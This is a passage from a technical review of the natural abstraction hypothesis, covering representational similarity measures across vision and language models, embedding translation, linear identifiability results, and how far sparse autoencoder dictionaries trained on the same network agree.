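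Some differences are too superficial to matter on either reading. A commenter on Harwood's post pointed out that people have measured length in metres, yards and cubits. The natural abstraction is distance, and the unit is a convention. A comparison of learners has to ignore such differences, but by a rule fixed in advance, since otherwise one could dismiss any disagreement as a difference of units.

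The loosest version of the hypothesis is only that some concepts are natural. Harwood asks its defenders to name one, and says he could always design a system that lacks it. Commenters offered the counting numbers, "atom" and "food", among others. Designing such a system is too easy if it can be as limited as he likes, because even a thermostat lacks nearly every concept. It is much harder if the system has to be generally capable.

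Convergence may also hold in some areas but not others. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom one commenter quoted as a partial supporter, would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects much larger differences in concepts that involve the learner itself. An AI might have no equivalent of "easy to understand", since ease isn't a property of the environment and the AI may have nothing like human effort.

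### What the replies predict

Wentworth's replies leave a testable claim, although it is weaker than the idea that all capable learners think alike. If there is one discrete set of concepts, learners should overlap more as they learn more of it. Suppose the set has 1,000 members and two learners each have 200 of them, chosen independently. They will share about 40, or 20% of each learner's concepts. If each has 900, they must share at least 800, and will typically share about 810, or 90%.

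Low overlap between weak learners is therefore compatible with the hypothesis. We can also use the overlap to estimate the size of the set, just as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. Here the estimate is $200 \times 200 / 40 = 1{,}000$. Ten such learners would together have about 893 different concepts, and an eleventh would add only about 21, whereas it would add nearly 200 if learners chose from a continuum.

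A real calculation would have to account for learners with similar goals or training, which don't choose independently and so make the set look smaller than it is. The result would also depend on the matching criterion.

Near misses can also help test whether the set of natural concepts is discrete. If it is, a concept in one learner should usually have either a very close counterpart in another learner or none at all. If the concepts form a continuum, every degree of resemblance should appear. This test works only if the natural concepts are far enough apart, because a discrete set could be so crowded that it is indistinguishable from a continuum in practice.

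The condition that learners be generally capable is the weakest point in Wentworth's position, because any disagreement can be explained after the fact by saying the learners weren't capable enough. One remedy is to predict that overlap between decompositions should increase as learners improve, which doesn't require a threshold for capability. If overlap stayed flat or fell over a wide range of capability, that explanation would no longer be credible.

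Even if similar networks agreed more as they grew larger, the trend would be ambiguous. Larger networks fit their training data better, so they could become more alike by learning the peculiarities of the same human text. A better test would vary the learners and the environment separately. One commenter on Harwood's post took the hypothesis to mean that the shared environment explains more of the agreement between learners than their similarity to each other does. On that reading, changing a network's goal or architecture should affect its concepts less than changing the world it learns about.

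Harwood suggests two ways to make the hypothesis more precise. The first, which he credits to Alex Altair, is to measure how different two goals must be before they produce substantially different concepts. Small changes in a goal might change the concepts only slightly, and large changes in the concepts might require an exponentially different goal.

Harwood also suggests separating the claim that the world has objective abstractions from the claim that learners use them, and then connecting the two with a theorem. The theorem might show, for example, that an agent can't achieve its goals better than chance unless those goals can be expressed in terms of the abstractions. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announces a talk by Santiago Cifuentes on a related result, that general agents contain models of their world even if they can observe only part of it. This result falls short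 of what Harwood asks for, since two agents could both have such models but build them from different concepts.

### What one disagreement would show

Suppose two capable networks, trained on the same data, really do have different concepts, and the difference isn't an artefact of the method used to compare them. What follows depends on the version of the claim:

| Version of the claim | What the disagreement would show |
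|---|---|
| All capable learners have the same concepts | A single clear case refutes it |
| Learners have subsets of one discrete set | Missing concepts are allowed, but many slight variants of the same concept count against it |
| General learners can acquire any natural concept | It counts against the claim only if one network can't learn the other's concept when it needs to |
| Learners with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals have similar concepts | It counts directly against the claim |
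| Some concepts are natural | Very little, unless the networks also disagree about the most plausible candidates |

Harwood considers the fourth version nearly trivial, but it could still be false. Two networks that differ only in their seed have the same inputs, training data, size and objective, so none of his four exemptions applies to them. However, they start from different weights and may see the data in a different order. If these differences were enough to give them different concepts, even this narrow version would be false, and broader versions that predict agreement between very different learners would be very hard to defend.

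Agreement between two networks that differ only in their random seed would be much less informative than disagreement. It would show that the seed doesn't matter, but it could result entirely from their shared data and architecture. Evidence for natural abstractions has to come from learners that differ in their senses, goals or constraints.

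## How similar whole representations are, and by what standard

A network trained on photographs and a network trained on text have inputs about as different as two learners can have, so they make a good test of the convergence claim. They share no neurons, and their activation spaces may differ in dimension, so comparing them requires a criterion for how well whole representations match. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups studied much the same vision and language models and reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they used different criteria.

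### From strict to loose

Five standards cover most of these comparisons:

| Standard | Differences it allows | What must be the same |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one match | The order of the features | Each feature and its strength on every input |
| Match after rotation | Any rotation or reflection of the activation space | All distances and angles |
| Match after a linear map | Any reversible mixing and stretching of the axes | Everything a linear probe can read |
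| Same neighbours | Anything that leaves each input's nearest neighbours alone | Which inputs are close to which |
| Match after any invertible function | Anything reversible | The information about the input |

Two representations can count as matching if one can be turned into the other by reordering its features, by rotating or reflecting the space, by applying an invertible linear map, or by applying any invertible function. Each of these transformations is a special case of the next, so representations that match by one standard also match by the looser ones.

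The neighbour standard doesn't fit neatly into this sequence. If four points lie at the north, south, east and west of a circle, stretching the picture threefold from east to west is a linear map, so a linear probe can read the same things before and after. But north's nearest neighbours were east and west before the stretch, and afterwards south is closer than either. Conversely, points on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7 have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1, 9 and 49, yet no linear map turns the first set into the second.

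### A rotation after which no feature matches

The rule that Paulo and Belrose applied to dictionaries, a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, is a version of the one-to-one standard. A small example shows how much it can miss. Suppose a network has four features, one along each axis of a four-dimensional space, and multiply all its activation vectors by the normalised Hadamard matrix

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

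Each column has length 1 and is at right angles to the other three, so this is a rotation and preserves every distance between inputs. The cosine similarity between an old axis and a new one is the corresponding entry of the matrix, so all sixteen are 0.5 or −0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, none of the four features has a match.

In higher dimensions, the same construction gives cosines closer to zero. In 1,024 dimensions they are ±1/32, or about ±0.03, which is typical of directions picked at random.

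A layer that starts by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, as most layers do, can absorb the rotation into those weights and compute the same results. But the rotation does affect sparsity. An input at $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, with one active feature, moves to $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, with four. A method that looks for sparse features could use this to recover the original axes if inputs contain only a few features at a time. Otherwise nothing in the data favours either set of axes, which may partly explain why dictionaries disagree.

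### When the standard is too loose

Allowing every invertible function creates the opposite problem. Any two networks A and B match, regardless of what they have learned, as long as each gives different inputs different vectors. The invertible function from A's vectors to B's recovers the input from A's vector and then applies B to it. For example, A could be the first few layers of a trained image classifier, and B could be a program that encrypts the pixels.

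Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also determines latents only up to an invertible function, but the result isn't trivial in their case because a natural latent leaves out most of the input.

Even linear maps are too flexible when there are few inputs. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, there is almost always a linear map that sends the inputs' vectors to any 1,024 chosen targets. A map is evidence of similarity only if it also works on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

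### Neighbour overlap and CKA

Exact matches don't occur in practice, so researchers use scores. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap starts by finding, for each of $n$ inputs, the $k$ other inputs with the closest vectors in network A, and does the same in network B. Writing these sets as $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$, the score is the average fraction they have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right|.$$

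Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs. First subtract the average vector from each network's activations. Then fill in a table $K_A$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of A's vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$, and make a table $K_B$ in the same way. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(K_A)_{ij}(K_B)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K_A)_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K_B)_{ij}^2}}.$$

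Both scores run from 0 to 1 and work for networks with different numbers of dimensions. Both equal 1 for the Hadamard rotation. For the stretched compass points, CKA is 0.78 and the overlap at $k = 2$ is 0.75, even though a linear map turns one representation into the other.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever their objective and whether they learn from images or text. The name compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, because both are produced by the same world and are all that the networks receive of it.

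For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues ran vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and language models on the captions, then counted how many of each image-caption pair's 10 nearest neighbours a vision model and a language model had in common. By this measure, language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models, a trend that CKA had shown only weakly.

The overlap was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got a score of 0.135. This means that an image and its caption share an average of 1.35 of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

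### Similarity by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways larger networks can look more similar without being so.

One is width. Suppose two networks assign random, unrelated $d$-dimensional vectors to the same $n$ inputs. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so each table of dot products has large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere. The two tables therefore resemble each other, and CKA is well above zero. Its chance level is about $d/n$ when $d$ is much smaller than $n$. For random vectors that spread equally in all directions, it is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 when $d = n$. In the pairs of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues tested, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8. The chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$,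 or about 0.01 in this experiment, and doesn't depend on width.

The other is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model to compare with which layer of a language model, so researchers usually try every pair and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs, and the more pairs researchers try, the higher the best score tends to be by chance alone.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right images, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search over layers. Many such shuffles show what scores arise by chance. If $\tau$ is the level that chance exceeds only 5% of the time and $s$ is the observed score, the calibrated score is

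$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart the vectors remain after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A variant of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks seemed to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are.

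Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a common global geometry. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is a weaker version of the Platonic representation hypothesis, because networks with the same distances must have the same neighbours. A weaker trend also remains, with a correlation of 0.45.

### Looking for neighbours among millions

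In a collection of 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, but they may not be very similar to it. Koepke and colleagues suspected that networks agreed on these neighbours partly because the collection had few better candidates. If a collection contains only two pictures of cars, a vision model and a language model will both pair them up. With thousands of cars to choose from, the vision model may pick one photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption that names the same make.

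They kept the original 1,024 images and captions but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. At $k = 10$, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with 15 million candidates. At $k = 1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, which is below one in a million at $k = 10$, but little agreement remains in absolute terms. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same enlarged collections, so the scoring method alone doesn't explain the fall.

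The overlap between images and text was stable when $k$ grew with the collection so that it always covered the closest 1%. Better language models were more similar to vision models at the 1% level, but not at $k = 10$ among a million candidates.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones less accurately than guessing the newer models' average would have. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction.

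One explanation for the remaining gap is that captions leave out most of what an image shows. Koepke and colleagues therefore used a language model to write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into classes. Longer descriptions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. CKA then reached 83–92% of its level between two vision models. Agreement on the order of all distances, from the closest pair of images to the most distant, reached only 51–58%.

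They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. The ImageNet figures don't fit this perfectly. Within a single class, such as one breed of dog, agreement between vision and language models on the order of distances was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models. The gap was about the same for class averages, where agreement was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The largest gap appeared only when all the distances were ranked together.

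### Which inputs go together, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to how Gröger and colleagues contrasted local with global similarity. Neighbour overlap is local, but it also records only which inputs are neighbours, not how far apart they are. CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why the two measures gave different results.

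To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global score that ignores distances. It compares the minimum spanning trees of two representations. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all $n$ inputs into one network. Each tree has $n-1$ links, and the score is the fraction of links that the two trees share. By this measure, the agreement between vision and language models remained after calibration and generally increased with capability, much as neighbour overlap did.

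They then added distances to both scores. A shared link between inputs $i$ and $j$ now counted only by a weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A(i,j) - \log D_B(i,j)|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the distances in the two representations, adjusted to a common scale, and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. As $\tau$ shrank, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened at both the local and the global scale. You and colleagues inferred that networks converge on relations and not on distances.

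Their settings were strict, though. If two distances differ by 10%, the link has a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$ but less than 0.0001 at $\tau = 0.01$, a setting they call moderate. Even a 1% difference reduces the weight to 0.37 at that setting. The result rules out near-exact agreement on distances, but not rougher agreement.

### A lattice of criteria

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies conflict mainly because their criteria differ in strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of representations that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances is the strongest criterion they consider. It implies agreement on the distances up to a common scale, which determine CKA. Agreement up to scale implies agreement on the order of the distances, which implies both the same neighbours and the same spanning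 tree. Neither of these last two implies the other, so the criteria form a branching structure called a lattice rather than a single line.

Taken literally, the Platonic hypothesis belongs at the top of the lattice, because its idealised learners agree on every distance. The evidence for it is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom. Two networks could give every input the same neighbours and still fail every test above that level.

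Comparing spanning trees adds little to measuring neighbour overlap at $k = 1$, because a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, they made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The number of other shared links exceeded chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that it increased with model size.

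They also repeated the experiment with larger collections, from 256 to 16,384 images. At $k = 10$, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap fell more slowly between different vision models, and hardly changed between copies of one language model trained from different seeds. Overlaps at the same ratio of $k$ to collection size were nearly equal. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to a change of scale, since an image's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. The two groups largely agree on these facts but differ on whether disagreement at the finer scale counts against convergence.

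Their sharpest criticism concerns calibration. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer because it depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all pairs of layers, the threshold tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the ones that match best. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the small model now scores higher.

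Shi and colleagues found such effects in real models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Family of language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared fixed layers, halfway through the networks or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. A corrected form of CKA whose chance level is zero gave almost the same trends with and without calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

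That reading is fair, but it isn't evidence for global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results also depend on how researchers preprocess the activations. For BLOOMZ at mid-depth, replacing the preprocessing of Huh and colleagues with a simpler kind changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

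Another result makes strong convergence between current vision and language models less likely. Two networks could rank pairs of inputs by distance in the same order but space them differently, and CKA would then understate how much they share. Shi and colleagues fitted the best order-preserving transformation for 136 pairs of models, but it explained almost nothing beyond a simple change of scale and offset, so the models do differ in which inputs they place closer together.

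### Translating between embedding spaces

Agreement is much stronger among text embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector for use in search. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to translate one model's vectors into another's, using a million vectors from each model but no text that both had embedded. Without matched pairs, the system has to rely on the shapes of the two clouds of vectors, so translation can work only if those shapes are similar.

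Vec2vec learns to translate one model's vectors into vectors that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's own. It also has to preserve the similarities between texts, and translating a vector there and back has to return it to its starting point. For the models GTE and GTR, untranslated vectors of the same text had a cosine similarity of 0.04, no better than chance. After translation from GTE to GTR, the cosine similarity was 0.75, and the correct text was the closest of 8,192 candidates 91% of the time. For some pairs of models, this accuracy reached 100%.

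*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that a map close to a rotation is enough. The method divides each cloud into 20 clusters and pairs clusters across clouds when their similarities to the other clusters follow the same pattern. It repeats this several times, fits a rotation to the resulting matches, and refines it. The correct text came first in 96–100% of cases.

These accuracies overstate how closely the vectors match. After Dar subtracted each model's average vector, translated vectors had a mean cosine of 0.49 to 0.71 with their targets, or angles of roughly 45 to 61 degrees. Unrelated texts are nearly at right angles, so a cosine of 0.5 is enough to identify the right one. But in 19 of the 20 translations, the mean cosine was below the 0.7 threshold that Paulo and Belrose used for features. Dar notes that subtracting the average lowers the cosines, because the average is a large part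 of every vector.

The five models are also closely related. All of them learned from text and were trained specifically to place texts with similar meanings near each other. Three of them started from the same network, BERT, and for some pairs of those three, the right text ranked first even without translation. Results were much weaker with CLIP, which learned partly from images, and accuracy there ranged from 0% to 72%. Jha and colleagues accordingly limit their conjecture to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data.

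### When equal predictions force a linear match

For some networks, a theorem explains why a linear map should be enough. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that predict an output $y$, such as the next word, from an input $x$ by

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))},$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation vector at the last layer and $g(y)$ is a vector for each possible output. GPT-2 and many image classifiers have this form. The theorem states that if two such networks make identical predictions, their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

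The proof takes a few lines. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs $a$ and $b$ is $f(x)\cdot(g(a)-g(b))$. If a second network, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, makes the same predictions, then

$$f'(x)\cdot(g'(a)-g'(b)) = f(x)\cdot(g(a)-g(b))$$

for every input. In a representation with $M$ dimensions, choose $M$ pairs of outputs whose difference vectors point in independent directions. This gives $M$ linear equations, and solving them yields $f'(x) = A f(x)$, with the same matrix $A$ for every $x$. The argument needs at least $M+1$ outputs that are sufficiently varied. Language models easily have enough, since GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 word pieces and represents its input in only a thousand or so dimensions.

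A theorem of this kind could establish at most a linear match, because applying any invertible matrix to $f$ leaves the predictions unchanged if $g$ changes to compensate. A Hadamard rotation of the last layer is one example. The directions that are features therefore can't be identified from the predictions alone.

A detail of training may determine which of these equivalent versions a network learns. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks that compress their input with one matrix and rebuild it with another. Without any penalty on the weights, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA at any sample size, although all were solving the same problem. With a standard penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 training examples onwards.

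The theorem also applies only to the last layer and assumes exactly equal predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions guarantee very little similarity between representations. In a five-label version of their construction, two classifiers arrange the labels around a circle, one in the order cat, dog, car, bus, tree and the other in the order cat, car, tree, dog, bus. Each places its inputs close to the correct label. If the label vectors have length 20 and the input vectors length 1, both classifiers give the correct label a probability above 99.999%, and their predictions differ by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. But cat is next to dog in only one of the arrangements, and no linear map converts one arrangement into the other.

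The two classifiers differ in which wrong answers they give the most probability, but those probabilities are too small to affect the usual measures. Wentworth and Lorell's example of the broken channel depended on equally tiny differences. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance measure, based on log-probabilities, that gives these small probabilities more weight. When two networks are close by that measure, their representations must be similar up to a linear map.

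The problem also occurs in trained models. Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks made predictions that were closer to each other by the new measure, and their representations were also more similar. The problem may affect language models less, because a sentence usually has several plausible continuations and their relative probabilities affect the training loss.

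### The standard that the convergence claim needs

The convergence claim is about concepts, so two learners can satisfy it without agreeing on the distance between every pair of photographs, let alone using the same axes. A vision model that groups cars by angle and a language model that groups them by make can both have the concept "car". The hypothesis predicts roughly this kind of agreement on broad categories between such different learners, and the evidence for this agreement has held up under calibration and in larger collections. It supports the hypothesis only modestly, because the language models learned from text written by people who can see.

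A high similarity score for two networks' whole representations doesn't identify which concepts the networks share. Landau and Keren (2026) make the related philosophical point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar patterns of activity don't determine what the activity represents. An internal state that responds to dogs may also respond to horses in poor light, and a similarity score can't determine whether the state represents only dogs or also dimly lit horses.

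A more suitable standard is therefore a linear map for particular concepts. If one network represents temperature, a linear map fitted from the other network's activations should recover that representation, including on new inputs. This standard allows for rotation and for information that only one network has, but it isn't trivial to meet, as it would be if any invertible function were allowed. It also requires more than the natural latent theorem guarantees, so a failure would be stronger evidence against a shared form of representation than against a shared concept.

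This standard still can't test whether the natural concepts form a discrete set. In the spinning gear example, with speed $\omega$ and temperature $T$, one network might store $\log \omega$ and $\log T$ on two axes, while another stores their sum and difference, $\log(\omega T)$ and $\log(\omega/T)$. Apart from scale, the two representations differ only by the 2 × 2 Hadamard matrix, so neighbour overlap and CKA both equal 1. Yet only the first network keeps speed and temperature separate, as the hypothesis predicts. Detecting the difference requires finding the directions each network actually uses and comparing them individually.

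## How far dictionaries trained on one network disagree

Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for finding the individual directions that a network uses. Before using them to compare two networks, one needs to know how well two dictionaries trained on the same network agree. Several groups have measured this, and their results range from almost no agreement to nearly complete agreement, depending on the dictionaries and the rule for matching them.

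### Pairing the features

The features in a dictionary have no meaningful order, so feature 12 in one run doesn't correspond to feature 12 in another. The simplest way to match them is to pair each feature in the first dictionary with the nearest one in the second, but two features can then have the same match. Hungarian assignment, a standard algorithm, avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

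Suppose the first dictionary contains features $a$ and $b$, and the second contains $c$ and $d$, with these cosine similarities:

| | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| $b$ | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Under the simple rule, $a$ and $b$ both match $c$, and at a threshold of 0.7 both count as shared. The Hungarian algorithm pairs $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$, because this pairing totals 1.2 and the alternative totals 1.0, so only $a$ counts as shared. In real dictionaries the choice of rule hardly matters. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of common features with both rules, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules' sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

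The choice of vectors to compare matters more. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoders and once on the decoders, and count a feature as shared only if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

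The 0.7 threshold has some basis in the data. Similarities between paired features fall into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, explained in an earlier post on this work that 0.7 excludes over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder pairings disagree. Even without the threshold, the two pairings gave different partners to more than 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000.

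### Less overlap in wider dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose did most of their tests on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained dictionaries of about 33,000 features on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. Two such dictionaries shared 42% of their features. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added dictionaries, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would have no counterpart however many dictionaries were trained.

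Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. The effect of having more active features was extreme in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from the largest network and one of the widest dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose tested. They concluded that sparse autoencoders seem to diverge with scale. A wider dictionary isn't a more capable learner, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts more overlap between more capable learners. When Gerasimov and colleagues kept the dictionary width at 16,384 features, 56–68% of features reappeared in nearly every run on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 34–48%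 on the much smaller GPT-2.

The effect of dictionary width also varied in their tests, so we can't yet conclude that larger dictionaries generally agree less. Quadrupling the number of features cut the share that almost never reappeared from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

Overlap also depends on how training limits the number of active features. TopK training keeps the $k$ strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. The older method, L1 training, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of feature strengths. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between L1-trained dictionaries than between TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had reported over 90% overlap for smaller L1-trained dictionaries on that model.

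### Features that only one run finds

At least some of the features missing from other runs appear to be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a larger language model describe each feature from 40 examples of text, then use the description to predict which of 200 new passages would activate it. Half of the passages did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the average accuracy was 72%.

Features that appeared in more runs tended to score higher, but a fair number that appeared in only one run also had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description was about 87% accurate, yet its cosine similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was 0.10. A single run therefore seems to miss many features that people would find interpretable.

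### Ninety-six dictionaries on GPT-2

With only two runs, a feature either has a match or it doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, which allowed them to estimate a reappearance rate for each feature. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, and learned from a billion tokens in the same order. For a feature $i$ in one dictionary, the rate is

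$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a match for } i}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75. A feature counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. By this standard, 52% of features were stable, about 10% were unstable, and the other 38% were in between.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept rising, at a slowing rate. Insufficient training therefore explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

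The unstable features also matter less to the network. Because stable features were active on more tokens (0.44% on average, against 0.18% for unstable ones), Gerasimov and colleagues compared deleting a set of stable features with deleting four times as many unstable ones. Deleting the unstable features barely changed how well the dictionary reconstructed the activations, and GPT-2's next-word predictions worsened only modestly when the altered reconstruction was fed back into it. Deleting the stable features did much more damage on both measures.

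Descriptions of unstable and stable features differ too. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32% of the stable group's. A typical unstable feature responds to "Tor" at the start of a word, and a typical stable one responds to phrases that refer back to something mentioned earlier. GPT-5, given only the descriptions, sorted features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

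The features that look most like human concepts are also the ones that most runs find, which mildly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. But rarity could explain part of the pattern, because the autoencoder has fewer examples of a rare feature to learn from, whatever the feature represents.

### Why one study finds 30% and the other 75%

The main experiments differ in several ways at once:

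| | Llama 3 8B | Pythia 160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | about 131,000 | about 33,000 | about 16,000 |
| Vectors that must match | encoder and decoder | encoder and decoder | decoder only |
| One-to-one pairing | yes | yes | no |
| Share found in another run | 30% | 42% | 75% on average |

The first two columns are from Paulo and Belrose, and the third is from Gerasimov and colleagues. In the last row, the average reappearance rate is the comparable figure, because it is the share of features expected to appear in a single other run. The 52% figure is stricter because it counts only features that nearly every run finds.

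Requiring the encoders to match can greatly reduce the number of features counted as shared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied both kinds of rule to dictionaries trained on images of handwritten digits. With a common training recipe, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but only about 2% met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. The gap may not be as large in language models, but the result shows that two groups using different rules could report very different figures for identical dictionaries.

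Dictionary width probably contributes too, given the trend Paulo and Belrose found. Training time works in the opposite direction, because their Pythia dictionaries learned from eight times as much text as the GPT-2 ones and still agreed less. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time to account for the gap between the two headline figures, so we can't say how much each contributes.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that high consistency is achievable, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on Pythia 160M. This score is the average cosine similarity of the paired features, not the percentage that match. The rarest features averaged 0.51 and the most frequent 0.96. Song and colleagues had searched for the training settings that gave the best agreement, so an arbitrary pair of published dictionaries may well score lower.

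Song and colleagues found TopK dictionaries more consistent than L1-trained ones, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Many features in Song and colleagues' L1-trained dictionaries were almost never active, which lowered the average consistency of those dictionaries. This may explain the conflict, but it also means that the ranking of methods depends on how well each is tuned.

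### A network that has learned nothing

Features that only one run finds would be hard to dismiss if a good description were enough to show that a feature is real. A network with random weights can test whether it is enough, because such a network hasn't learned any concepts.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model described the features and tried to recognise from the descriptions where they were active. In many cases the descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained network, especially in the larger models.

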